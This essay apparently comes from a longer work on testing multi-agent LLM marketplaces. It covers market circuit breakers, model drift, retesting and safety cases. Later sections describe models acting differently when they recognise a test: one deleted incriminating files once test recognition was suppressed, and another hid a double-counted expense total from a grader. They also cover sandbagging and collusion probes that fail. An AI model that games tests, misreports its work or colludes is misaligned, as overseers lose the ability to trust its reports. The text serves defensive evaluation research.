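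The five-second pause in 2010 is the most famous success. The futures price had been falling for minutes and began to rise shortly after the pause. But this was one event, and nobody can rerun that afternoon without the pause to check whether it caused the recovery. FIA also reports that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but far fewer orders were waiting in the market than before. The pause applied only to futures and left individual shares unprotected. After it ended, some shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000, because the only remaining offers were ones that dealers had never expected anyone to accept. Exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades.

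US regulators responded with trading pauses for single shares, and later with limits that moved with each share's price. On 24 August 2015, when prices fell steeply at the opening, these limits triggered nearly 1,300 halts in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. A fund that holds many shares is hard to value while some of them are not trading, so one halt could make it harder to restart trading elsewhere. Each circuit breaker worked as intended, but the trouble came from hundreds of them operating at once. Exchanges should therefore test circuit breakers together as well as individually.

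China's experience was worse. In January 2016, its exchanges introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. The market closed early on two of the first four days, the second time after less than half an hour of trading. The authorities then suspended the rule. Many observers concluded that investors had hurried to sell before the market could close, which economists call the magnet effect. The two thresholds were also so close together that, once trading had paused, sellers knew a small further fall would close the market.

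In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, US shares fell by at least 7 per cent on four days, each time triggering a market-wide pause. The falls did not reach the next threshold, 13 per cent, on any of those days. A study led by the exchanges found no sign of a magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell as a threshold nears, and judged that the pauses had worked as intended. However, the exchanges were assessing their own rules and had no similar market without pauses for comparison. On balance, the evidence suggests that pauses can stop a fall that feeds on itself, especially a very fast one, but that a badly chosen threshold can make matters worse.

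A pause also helps only if somebody uses the time. In 2010, it gave long-term buyers time to notice that prices were low. If all ten agents in the headphone market stop for five seconds and then continue with the same memories and instructions, they will probably do what they would have done without the pause. A pause there should be long enough for the owners to look at what is happening, or for a new seller to enter.

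A circuit breaker also has to match the speed of the failure. Suppose the marketplace freezes prices whenever the average rises by 20 per cent in a day. Sellers that raise prices by 1 per cent a day will be charging 20 per cent more in less than three weeks without ever triggering the freeze. A cap on the price itself would stop them, but also honest sellers whose costs had risen. And because circuit breakers only guard against abnormal prices, a firm can still ruin itself through millions of trades at fairly normal ones, as Knight's losses showed.

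### How far the comparison goes

A trading algorithm can only place, change or cancel orders, and each order has a handful of fields, so an exchange can check every order before accepting it. A marketplace could check an agent's payments and posted prices in the same way, but no simple filter will recognise a persuasive lie or a promise to a rival. ESMA says trading algorithms must be testable and controllable. It would be much harder to make a language model with memory and web access meet that standard.

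Markets also have better records and clearer failures. Few people dispute that something has gone wrong when a large company's shares trade for a cent. Despite these advantages, regulators have not yet made firms test their algorithms together. This is discouraging, but it isn't evidence that joint tests fail, since no regulator seems to have tried them on a large scale.

Secrecy is probably one reason. A trading firm depends on its algorithm for income and doesn't want rivals to study how the algorithm reacts to a crash. Developers of language-model agents have less to hide in one respect, because many agents run on the same few commercial models, which a tester can pay to use, unlike a competitor's trading algorithm. The tester would still have to guess at the agents' prompts and memories.

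The greater difference may be control over the market. An exchange handles every order placed on it, so it can reject, slow or stop them. A marketplace operator has similar power over the trades it handles. In a sandbox economy with no single operator, there may be nobody who can pause all the agents at once. If one site blocked a trade, the agents could continue it through email or another site.

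Where a market has an operator, Regulation SCI's yearly backup test would be a sensible starting point for a joint test of how agents behave. For the backup test, an exchange selects the members it most needs and has them connect on the same day. The owner of a large agent marketplace could do the same with its biggest sellers, using invented goods and money. Instead of a power cut, it could stage a false rumour or a sudden shortage and see whether prices recover. Sellers would not have to reveal their models or prompts, because their agents could take part through the interface they already use to trade.

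## How long a test result stays valid

Suppose a marketplace runs a joint test with ten large sellers in January and sees no rise in prices. By the summer, some owners will have moved their agents to newer models. Other agents will run on the same models but have six months of trading in memory. Some owners will have rewritten their agents' prompts or added tools, perhaps because the test showed the agents were losing sales. The group trading in the summer will therefore differ from the one that passed in January.

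### The lifetime of a mix

A simple calculation shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose the sellers use m different models, and owners replace each model after T weeks on average, at random times and independently of one another. A change to any of the m models changes the mix, so the mix lasts T/m weeks on average. The probability that it is still the same after t weeks is

e^(−mt/T)

If each of ten models goes an average of 26 weeks before it changes, the mix stays the same for an average of 2.6 weeks. A four-week test campaign would end with the mix it started with about 21 per cent of the time. Even then, the mix would last only another 2.6 weeks on average.

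The formula uses the number of different models, not the number of agents. If all ten sellers shared one model, the mix would stay the same for 26 weeks, but then every seller would change at once.

Many replacements may not matter, and this is the main thing the calculation leaves out. If only one in five affects how often prices climb, the result stays valid for 13 weeks on average and outlasts a four-week campaign 74 per cent of the time. Nobody has measured this share for agent markets, and it probably depends on which failure is being tested. For example, a new version might garble a message format but price headphones exactly as the old one did. The calculation also leaves out new sellers, prompts and memories, which can make a result expire sooner.

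### The pace of replacement

New models come out more often than owners have to switch models. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks. GPT-4 led it for 352 days, but Epoch AI counts 17 leading models between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median of about seven weeks at the top. Some of them lost the lead by margins too small to be statistically significant. Updates within one model family can be just as quick. According to endoflife.date, a site that tracks software releases, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Sol seven weeks later.

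A model's retirement date limits how long an owner can wait to replace it. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice in *Model deprecations*. OpenAI promises six months for most models but as little as two weeks for previews. In October 2026, it gave only three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Google publishes the earliest date it may retire a model.

| Model | Release | Retirement date | Time available |
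|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 months |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | Not before October 2026 | At least 16 months |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | August 2024 | January 2027 | 29 months |

If owners kept each model for 60 weeks, a mix of ten would last six weeks. If they upgraded every seven weeks, the mix would last about five days. The figure of 26 weeks for how long owners keep a model is a guess between these extremes.

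Several models may also need replacing at the same time. OpenAI set the same shutdown date, 11 December 2026, for GPT-5, three of its variants and two older reasoning models. Grouping shutdowns this way leaves longer periods between changes, but each change is larger.

Retiring a model can also make an old test impossible to repeat. Hui and colleagues obtained FLARE's published results with GPT-4.1, which OpenAI plans to shut down in January 2027. Anthropic acknowledges that retirement deprives researchers of models they need for comparisons. Newer models may also not support the same test. One of FLARE's mutations changes an agent's temperature, which can't be done with Anthropic's models from Claude 4.7 onwards because they reject any temperature except the default.

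### Changes between versions, and without one

The best-known study of version drift, now mainly of historical interest, is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, which the March version of GPT-4 supplied and the June version mostly skipped, so the drop doesn't show that GPT-4 had become much worse at arithmetic. Without that request, its accuracy fell only from 59.6 to 51.0 per cent. The June version scored close to 50 per cent because it called almost every number composite, and half the numbers were composite.

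An update can also make some correct answers wrong while raising the average score. Sheng and Lu (2026) call each such change a negative flip in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. They compared older and newer versions of small open models. On one programming benchmark, the older versions had solved between 121 and 296 problems, and the newer ones failed 17 to 40 of those. They also looked for warning signs, such as low confidence, but no single sign worked best for every task and update. A tester therefore can't assume that a seller whose average score has improved still handles every situation it used to.

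Several studies report that results changed even though the model's name stayed the same. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) measured how strongly an evaluator model influenced agents that adapted to it. With one dated version of GPT-4o, the effect was strong in all eight runs in May 2026 and exactly zero in all eight in June. The paper concludes that OpenAI must have updated the model without announcing it. That is possible, but eight exact zeros could also come from a fault in the test software, such as a failure to read the model's answers.

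*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) gives a more detailed account of how a model changed between June and August while its version stayed fixed. One component of the model's bias halved while a related one stayed the same, and the model began to refuse two questions on veterinary topics. The study suggests that the cause was the software that serves the model, which customers can't keep unchanged by choosing a version. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that database code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a safety check the next. A single failure could easily be chance, because the model writes different code each time.

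In one scoring task, a month-old result was a better guide to a model than a fresh result from a different model. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), researchers repeatedly asked chatbots to score the same presidential actions. After 25 days, the scores from four of the set-ups had moved by an average of 0.46 to 0.62 points. On any one day, the scores from these set-ups differed from other models' scores by 0.67 to 0.88 points.

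A small change in each agent can have a large effect on a group near a tipping point. In De Marzo and colleagues' formula, a group keeps a lasting majority only if β, the strength of each agent's tendency to follow the others, is above 1. Suppose an update lowers β from 1.1 to 0.9. When 60 per cent of the group favours an option, an agent's chance of choosing it falls only from 61 to 59 per cent. A tester who gave each version that choice 1,000 times would probably miss the difference, but the group would no longer keep a lasting majority.

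### Agents that change while they run

Agents can drift without any update because they remember what has happened to them. *Agent Drift* (2026) projects that drift becomes detectable after a median of 73 interactions and then speeds up. Those figures come from a simulation, not from deployed agents, so they are a hypothesis about when to check for drift. AI Village offers stronger evidence that memory contributes to drift, because Gemini 2.5 Pro came to expect the interface errors it had recorded there.

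A tester who starts runs from saved markets should therefore include memories of different ages, as well as new models that inherit an old model's notes. When an owner upgrades a seller to a new model, the seller usually keeps its memory, so the new model may start with a record of which rivals match price cuts. Tests of the new model with an empty memory would miss whatever it does with that record.

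### Results that change what people do

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that a pattern in past data may stop holding once a government bases a policy on it, an argument now called the Lucas critique. For example, past data might show that unemployment is low when inflation is high. If the government then raises inflation to create jobs, workers and firms will come to expect it and set wages and prices accordingly, and the extra jobs may disappear. Lucas wanted economists to model how people make decisions, so that they could work out how those decisions would change under a new policy.

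Suppose a tester measures how sellers respond to one another's prices, puts these response functions into a mean-field model, and concludes that capping prices at 20 per cent above cost would keep them from climbing. The critique applies directly, because the tester measured the responses in a market without a cap, and sellers may treat a cap as the normal price once it is introduced.

Unlike the economists Lucas criticized, the tester can add the cap and run the same agents again to see how they react. But the simulation doesn't include the agents' owners. An owner may tell the seller to charge just under the cap, give it a tool for adding delivery fees, or move it to a model that bargains harder. The critique is therefore most serious for shortcuts that use responses measured under old rules, and for markets where owners can easily change their agents.

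A prediction can also change the outcome it describes. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues named this performative prediction in 2020. Suppose prices would climb in 12 per cent of markets if nobody published a forecast. For each percentage point in a published forecast, owners add safeguards that lower the rate by half a point. Publishing 12 per cent therefore brings the rate down to 6. If the tester then publishes 6, owners relax and the rate rises to 9. If the tester keeps publishing the latest rate, the next results are 7.5 and 8.25, and the series settles at 8 per cent, the only forecast that stays correct after publication.

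If owners reacted three times as strongly, the rate would swing between 0 and 12 per cent and never settle. Perdomo and colleagues proved a general condition under which predictions settle, which requires the world to respond weakly enough to each new prediction. But an accurate forecast isn't necessarily the most useful. If publishing a forecast of 12 per cent cuts the rate to 6, the forecast was wrong but shoppers are better off.

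Published results can also do harm. If a test shows that prices double when stock is scarce and most sellers use the cheap model, a dishonest seller learns when to hold back stock. Neither problem matters much when one company tests its own agents, keeps the results private and leaves the agents unchanged.

A change made to save money can invalidate a test result. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. He then asked it questions about topics such as gaining resources and accepting shutdown. Even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful, its answers looked like those of a model trained only on correct advice. When he switched off its reasoning, the answers worsened steadily as the harmful share rose. The experiment used small models and deliberately harmful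 training. However, owners often shorten or disable reasoning to cut costs, so testers should record the reasoning setting and test with reasoning both on and off.

### Retesting after a change

The most obvious remedy is to retest whenever something changes. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on a fixed set of cases and a fresh set. It also defines a simple measure of drift between versions t and t+1:

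D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

Here g_t(x) is the type of action that version t chooses in case x. A tester could give the old and new versions of a seller the same 1,000 recorded market situations and note whether each version cuts, holds or raises its price. If the two versions choose differently in 90 of them, D is 9 per cent.

That figure needs a baseline, because an unchanged agent also varies. Kaplan recommends a null test, which compares two samples from the same version. He cites Chen and colleagues, who found that GPT versions differed from themselves in 2.8 and 7.0 per cent of cases. If the old seller differs from itself in 7 per cent of situations, most of the 9 per cent is noise. D also doesn't detect changes within a type of action, such as a seller cutting its price by 1 per cent instead of 10. It describes one agent at a time, so a low D doesn't guarantee that the group will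 behave as before.

Retesting the group takes much longer. The earlier plan of 35 configurations with 300 runs each took about a week of machine time. Ten models, each replaced every 26 weeks, produce 20 replacements a year, so repeating the plan after each one would take about 21 weeks of machine time a year. The marketplace could instead run the plan only after updates with an unusually high D, but it might then miss a small shift near a tipping point. A yearly check, like the validation that EU rules require of trading firms, would take much less machine time but would come after about 20 replacements.

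The trigger also depends on someone noticing the change. Anthropic and OpenAI notify customers who use a retiring model and advise them to test its replacement, but they don't notify the other nine sellers in the market. A marketplace could require owners to report new models, prompts and tools. To catch unreported updates, it could also send every seller the same few hundred test questions each day and look for a shift in the answers. Nobody can enforce either measure in an open environment.

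### Testing newcomers in advance

To prepare for a model that doesn't exist yet, a tester can replace one seller with a series of stand-ins: older versions, models from other companies, and scripted agents that cheat or malfunction. Testing 19 stand-ins with 300 runs each takes about four days for one seller and 40 days for all ten.

If prices rarely climb with any of the 19 models, and the next model is effectively a random draw from the same pool, there is only a one in 20 chance that it will do worse than all of them. That assumption of a random draw is doubtful, because new models tend to be more capable than old ones. The tester can check it by using only models released before a certain date as stand-ins, then seeing whether the results for later models fall within the same range. Open-weight models are best for this because developers can't withdraw copies that others have already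 downloaded. Replacing one seller at a time also misses any failure that occurs only with two new sellers at once.

### Carrying over old evidence

If most updates change little, old results are still useful after an update, and Bayesian methods let a tester keep part of that evidence. One such method, the power prior, gives each old run a weight between 0 and 1. With a weight of 0.5, 300 clean runs of the old mix count as 150. The tester then needs about 150 clean runs of the new mix, instead of 300, to support an upper bound of 1 per cent on the failure rate.

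Using old runs to reduce the number of new ones raises the risk of approving a worse mix. If the update has raised the true failure rate to 2 per cent, 300 new runs would all pass only about 0.2 per cent of the time, but 150 would all pass about 5 per cent of the time, making approval about 20 times as likely. The old runs also lose value quickly. If every replacement halves their weight, the original 300 count as fewer than 40 after three replacements, which takes about eight weeks in the ten-model example.

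The conclusion depends heavily on the weight given to old results, so a tester should base that weight on evidence. If a marketplace has been retested after 30 earlier updates, its testers could check how often the failure rate changed and by how much. If it hardly changed after 29 updates and jumped after one, a single weight of 0.5 describes the risk badly. The testers would do better to assume that the next update will probably change nothing but has a small chance of making the old results worthless. A few dozen new runs would then be enough to rule out most large jumps, but not small ones.

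### Monitoring in use

Monitoring measures the current population directly instead of predicting it. But Reid and colleagues warn in the 2026 report that some oversight methods depend on properties of current models that may not last. A monitor that relies on agents' written reasoning, for example, would become much less useful if later models stopped writing it in a form people can follow.

The main drawback of monitoring is that real customers suffer the failures it detects. Suppose a firm has 100 headphone markets open each month, testing led it to expect price climbs in 1 per cent of them, and an update has raised the rate to 4 per cent. If the firm investigates whenever four or more markets have a climb in the same month, it has about a 57 per cent chance of noticing the change in the first month. It will also have a false alarm in about 2 per cent of normal months. By the time it investigates,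 at least 24 shoppers will have paid too much. Monitoring is even less suitable for failures so serious that a single one is unacceptable.

Monitoring data also go out of date. If the mix changes every 2.6 weeks, a month of records combines several mixes, and a dangerous mix that lasted only a few days may not show up in the average. The marketplace should therefore log each seller's model and prompt version at every trade. If prices start to climb, it can look for a change that came just before and ask the owner to reverse it, which is possible only while the developer still offers the old model.

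## Combining evidence from weights with evidence from simulations

Retesting a market after every update can take months of machine time a year, so evidence that doesn't need a new run would be valuable. Some of it could come from examining the models' weights. A developer can examine a model once and use the findings for every collective that includes it, so four models need only four examinations, however many mixes they can form. After an update, only the updated model has to be examined again.

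### Three positions

One view is that testing the collective can replace assurance based on the agents' weights. Shoppers lose money through posted prices and payments, which a simulation run records directly, and a seller's weights affect shoppers only through what the seller does. The best evidence for this view comes from Baumann and Starnini, who don't defend it but predicted cascades from a model's yes-or-no answers alone.

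But tests can miss important failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long-running tasks failed in new ways during limited internal use. The company's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured these failures, and it paused access to the model. This is evidence against relying on tests alone. However, OpenAI found the failures by using the model, so they are not evidence for examining weights.

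Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* provides a better counterexample. The model took no misaligned action, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct, in any of 100 test scenarios. If those were random draws from real use, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 3 per cent on the rate of such actions. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test, the rate rose to as much as 8 or 9 per cent, which repeating the ordinary test would not have revealed.

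Weight-level evidence that every member of a collective is sound is not enough to show that the collective is. In the naming game, GPT-4o agents that individually favoured neither word almost always settled on the same one in large populations. Few people openly defend relying on weight-level evidence alone, but anyone who approves a collective because each of its models passed an examination is doing so.

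A full examination of an agent would cover its response to every history, and Flint and colleagues calculated what large populations would do from a table of such responses. But their calculation also needed the rule for pairing agents, which isn't in the weights. Including these responses in the examination also changes what "sound" means. A seller now counts as sound only if its reactions to other sellers can't combine to push prices up, and someone has to show that for the group.

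Reid and colleagues argue that each kind of evidence covers something the others don't. They recommend "convergent evidence" from several methods, including simulations, observational data and deliberate attacks. This is the most plausible position, but it is vague until someone states which claim each piece of evidence supports.

### Assurance cases

An assurance case, usually called a safety case in writing on AI, is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) notes that aviation and nuclear power already use such cases, and suggests that AI companies and governments could too. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about applying them to the most advanced AI systems as still at an early stage.

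The owner of the headphone market might claim that prices will stay within 20 per cent of cost in at least 99 of every 100 markets it opens this quarter. That claim depends on several other claims.

| Supporting claim | Evidence from simulations | Evidence from weights |
|---|---|---|
| Prices rarely climb in the tested configurations | 300 clean runs of each | None |
| The test oracle recognises a price climb | Runs with planted climbs | None |
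| Agents behave in deployment as they did in the tests | Runs with and without obvious clues | Runs with signs of test recognition suppressed |
| No seller has a hidden goal | Little, unless the goal affects a run | Classifiers trained to detect such goals |
| The deployed market contains the agents that were tested | None | None |

Writing the case down exposes the last row, which only registration records could support.

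How much test results can show also depends on whether the model could deliberately distort them. Anthropic's 2024 sketches of safety cases describe a developer who can't rule out that its model is able to underperform on purpose in capability tests or undermine monitoring. In that case, runs that reveal no problems could mean that the agents are safe or that they are hiding dangerous capabilities or behavior, and the developer needs other evidence to tell which.

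### Contracts between agents

Assume-guarantee reasoning is a way to prove a property of a whole system from its parts. Each part has a contract, which states what the part guarantees as long as certain conditions hold. If the parts' guarantees together ensure all those conditions, a property of the whole follows without a simulation. Computer scientists developed the method in the early 1980s for programs that run at the same time.

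Suppose headphones cost every shop $50. The marketplace and its sellers have these contracts:

- If every seller posts one price a day, the marketplace sends them all an accurate list of those prices the next morning.
- If the list is accurate, each seller posts one price that day, with a margin over cost of at most half the highest margin on the list, plus $5.

The contracts depend on each other, but the argument isn't circular, because each day's list contains only the previous day's prices. If yesterday's highest margin was M, no margin today can exceed 0.5M + 5, which is at most $10 when M is at most $10. So a market that starts with every price at or below $60 never goes above $60.

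More generally, if each seller's margin is at most a × M + b, and a is below 1, the highest margin that can sustain itself is

b / (1 − a)

With a = 0.5 and b = $5, this is $10. With a = 0.9 it is $50, so prices could reach $100. With a = 1 there is no ceiling, and prices could rise by $5 every day even though each seller only follows its rivals and adds a little. The number of sellers doesn't appear in the formula, so the proof covers a market of 1,000 as well as one of four, a conclusion that no simulation of a small market could justify by itself.

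At best, a language-model seller will keep such a contract nearly always. If each of four sellers breaks it on one day in 10,000, about 1.2 per cent of 30-day markets will have at least one breach. What sellers may charge after a breach depends on the contract's wording. Suppose one seller takes a margin of $100. The contract allows its rivals at most $55 the next day and $32.50 the day after, and if nobody breaks it again, the limit is below $13 by the fifth day. An alternative contract might read, "If no rival charged more than $60 yesterday, I will not charge more than $60 today." It gives the same ceiling in normal times, but after a single breach its condition no longer holds and the sellers may charge anything.

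Contracts for language-model agents are hard to state because most of what matters isn't a number. "Does not mislead shoppers" and "does not collude" are harder to define than a margin. The conditions that could lead an agent to break its contract are also hard to list. A seller might keep to its margin on an ordinary day but break the contract after a rival proposes a truce, a rumour of a shortage spreads, or its notes fill up with records of failed price cuts.

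They are also hard to verify. To support the claim that a seller's breach rate is below one in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 decisions from that seller without a breach. That is feasible, since each decision takes only one or a few model calls, but the bound applies only to situations like those in the sample. A proof from the weights would have to cover every message a rival could send. The Alan Turing Institute's *Multi-Agent System Testing* warns that formal verification scales poorly to complex groups whose members learn, and recommends combining testing with monitoring.

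Enforcing the contract with ordinary software is more practical. If the marketplace rejects every price above the limit, the proof depends on a few lines of code and not on the sellers' weights. This works only for promises about things the marketplace controls.

### Whether behaviour depends on recognising the test

Evaluation awareness can bias every run in the same direction, so repeating the runs can't remove the bias. Evidence from inside the model is especially useful here because a tester can change what the model represents about its situation without changing the situation itself.

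As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 two nearly identical prompts to find a direction in its activations that corresponds to being tested. One prompt described an AI being tested through a simulated conversation, and the other described an AI having a conversation with a user. The researchers subtracted the second prompt's activations from the first's to get a vector, then pushed the model's activations away from this vector at every step as it worked on the test scenarios. They also tried vectors related to fiction, suspicious content and simulation.

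The unaltered model mentioned that it might be in a test in more than 80 per cent of the 100 scenarios. Suppressing any one of the vectors made such remarks less common. For most vectors, the model then took misaligned actions in at most 5 per cent of scenarios, and the highest rate was 8 to 9 per cent. Ten randomly chosen vectors of the same strength produced no misaligned actions, so disturbing the model probably does not by itself explain the increase. In one scenario, the model refused to delete incriminating files and did not mention a test, but it deleted them after the researchers suppressed the vector. Anthropic considers this suggestive evidence that the model had recognised the test without saying so.

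In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, the rate rose from zero to a few per cent, while in a test about financial crimes it stayed at zero. Even the highest rate was below the older Claude Sonnet 4's rate of about 11 per cent, so Anthropic concludes that the newer model's good behaviour depends only partly on recognising tests.

Later results are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a similar experiment on 200 scenarios. Only one of three vectors clearly reduced remarks about testing and increased misaligned behaviour, and it came from examples of agents that act differently when watched. Control vectors, made from pairs of sentences such as one about a train arriving and one about it leaving, changed misaligned behaviour by a similar or smaller amount. The result is therefore much weaker evidence than the one for Sonnet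 4.5, where the controls had no such effect.

Anthropic also measured Mythos 5's evaluation awareness with vectors, with a tool that translates activations into words, and by asking the model. The three measures agreed only weakly. Test scenarios based on real coding sessions looked much like deployment according to the vectors, but not according to the other two measures. A tester who used only the vectors might wrongly conclude that the scenarios were realistic enough.

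Suppression may also remove more than the model's recognition of tests. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that suppression modestly increased some misaligned behaviour in that model, along with an alternative explanation, that wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. In that case, the model would also wonder this in deployment, and the suppressed model would be less careful than the one customers use.

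Newer models make the problem more pressing. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reproduces findings by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) that the model spontaneously raised the possibility of a test in 9.8 per cent of runs in one evaluation. When the institute showed it pairs of real deployment records and synthetic copies and asked which was which, it was right 95 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the older Opus 4.7. Testers can no longer assume that a simulation will convince a model, although a model that can spot a fake when asked won't necessarily look for one unprompted.

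For the headphone market, a tester could run the same configuration normally, with the signs suppressed in all ten agents, and with them suppressed in one agent at a time. Suppose prices climb in 2 per cent of normal runs, in 6 per cent of runs with the signs suppressed in all ten agents, and in 2 per cent of runs with random vectors. The tester should then stop using 2 per cent as an estimate for deployment, but shouldn't rely on 6 per cent either, because no deployed agent will have altered activations. Three equal rates would give the tester some reassurance, though the vector might have missed the relevant part of the model. The experiment needs access to the weights of every agent, which the owner of a single seller won't have.

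### Which situations need a run

Evidence from inside a model could also show which inputs a decision depends on. If the headphone seller's price depended only on its three rivals' latest prices, a tester would need to measure the seller's response to 1,000 combinations instead of 10^15 price histories. At 200 queries per combination, that would take 200,000 queries, a tenth of the number Baumann and Starnini used for each post.

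Testers can do part of this without the weights, by changing one input at a time and seeing whether the price changes, but they will miss inputs they don't think to vary. In one case from the Opus 5 card, the model was auditing expenses and noticed that two rules covered the same receipt. It wrote that it would include both charges and note the overlap. At the same point, a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns activations into short descriptions, produced phrases such as "the grader likely won't care", although nobody had mentioned a grader. The model then reported the double-counted total without the note. A tester who saw this could add a condition to the simulation, such as telling agents that an auditor will read every line.

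Such descriptions suggest hypotheses but don't establish causes, because the language model that produces them may invent a plausible account. Rerunning the audit with and without the extra instruction would provide better evidence. The pipeline that found the case also searched mainly transcripts that other monitors had already flagged, so it can't show how often this happens.

Anthropic has also used attribution graphs, which trace how features inside a model contribute to its output, to investigate Claude Opus 4.6. If the graphs for 50 cases showed that a seller's price didn't depend on a rival's greeting, the tester could reasonably give greetings a low priority. But the graphs would describe only those 50 cases, and the greeting might still matter on a day when stock runs out. A few random checks of the ignored inputs are therefore worthwhile.

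### Looking inside a group

In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) examined the activations of several agents together to detect secret collusion. They trained a probe, a small classifier of activations, on committee discussions in which they had told some agents to collude. Their framework, HELIOS, runs the probe on each agent and combines the scores to classify the group as colluding or not.

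Combining the scores is difficult because the best method depends on how many agents are colluding, which nobody knows. Ten agents can form 1,013 different groups of two or more. Suppose each honest agent's score varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If two of the ten collude and their scores each rise by 3, the highest score rises by about 3.4 of its own standard deviations, and the average by only 1.9 of its own. If all ten collude and each score rises by 1, the average rises by 3.2 standard deviations and the highest score by only 1.7. Rose and colleagues know of no test that is best in every case, and no single method performed best across their experiments.

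They report accuracy as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen colluding case scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. They applied the trained probes to a new task, blackjack games in which colluding agents used public signals to share what they knew about the cards. The best method reached 0.99 to 1.00 on each of four models. Claude Sonnet, given the transcripts and examples from the probes' training data, caught only 11 of 20 colluding runs.

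The probes transferred only partly to settings where collusion emerged without an instruction. That matters for the headphone market, because nobody tells its sellers to collude. Transcripts are a poor alternative in such settings. In one of them, the agents openly wrote about coordinating in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes.

Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, found a larger problem. In earlier tests, every colluding agent had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had. A probe could therefore score well by detecting the instruction, whatever the agent decided. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction and refused it. Rose and colleagues' probe method scored 0.46 at telling colluders from refusers, which is no better than chance. Another detector, AcMAS, flags agents whose internal state differs from the norm. Mohsin and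 Rahman's version of it flagged 88 per cent of the colluders and 85 per cent of the refusers.

They then trained a probe with refusers among its honest examples. It separated the two groups perfectly, but its score fell from 1.00 to 0.61 when they removed the instruction from the text the model was processing. The probe had mostly been responding to a sentence that told the refusers they had decided not to take part. Testing after a committee has voted can also inflate the results. A simple rule that looks for votes for the colluders' option scores 0.990 after the vote but detects nothing before it.

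The agents' decisions do leave some trace. Mohsin and Rahman gave agents the same prompt, let each choose whether to collude, and trained a probe on those choices. With the instruction removed, the probe scored 0.73. At a threshold that raised false alarms in 1 per cent of honest cases, it caught 45 per cent of attempts to collude. If one market in 1,000 is collusive, 10,000 markets would produce about 100 false alarms and four or five correct ones. An owner could use such alarms to choose which logs to read, but not to shut markets down automatically.

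Their most encouraging result concerns goals that no prompt reveals. They trained some agents to collude, so that the goal was in the weights, and the probes identified these agents with a score of 0.995. The probes could identify them even from messages written before any of the colluders had publicly argued for their option. A simulation may never expose such a goal. A seller might trade honestly in all 300 runs because none offered a good enough opportunity to act on it, but a probe could still give the tester a reason to look further.

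Activations could also help testers choose what to simulate next. A tester could record them during every run and then look for deployed agents whose activations differ from all of those records. The AcMAS result shows that unusual activations aren't necessarily dangerous, so each one flagged should prompt a new simulation of that situation, not a conclusion that the agent is dangerous. Prices may also rise without any seller deciding to collude. If each seller has merely learned that cutting prices is unprofitable, even a perfect collusion probe would find nothing, and the evidence would have to come from the simulation runs.

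### Two arguments and a shared mistake

In engineering, a multi-legged argument supports one conclusion with separate lines of evidence, or legs. In 2003, Robin Bloomfield and Bev Littlewood analysed how much confidence the extra legs add. Suppose simulations and an examination of the models' weights both suggest that the headphone market is safe. If each leg is wrong 10 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong 1 per cent of the time.

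Now suppose half of each leg's error comes from one assumption that both rely on. The assumption is false 5 per cent of the time, and both legs are then wrong. In the other 95 per cent of cases, each leg must be wrong with a probability of 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3 per cent, to keep its total at 10 per cent. The chance that both are wrong is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053

or about 5.3 per cent, more than five times the figure for independent legs.

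| Argument | Chance that every leg is wrong |
|---|---|
| One leg | 10% |
| Two independent legs | 1% |
| Two legs that share half of their error | 5.3% |
| Three legs with the same shared error | 5.0% |
| Two legs, after halving the chance that the shared assumption is false | 2.8% |

A third leg with the same weakness is almost worthless. The tester would gain much more by checking the shared assumption.

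Evidence from weights and evidence from simulations probably both depend on the assumption that the deployed agents are the ones the tester examined. If a provider changes a model without announcing it, or an unknown seller joins, both kinds of evidence apply to a different market from the deployed one. Both probably also depend on the assumption that a test brings out the behaviour that matters. Researchers often record activations during test runs, so if an agent behaves well because it recognises a test, its activations in those runs may look harmless too. Experiments that suppress this recognition test the assumption directly, so they are more valuable than another set of ordinary runs.

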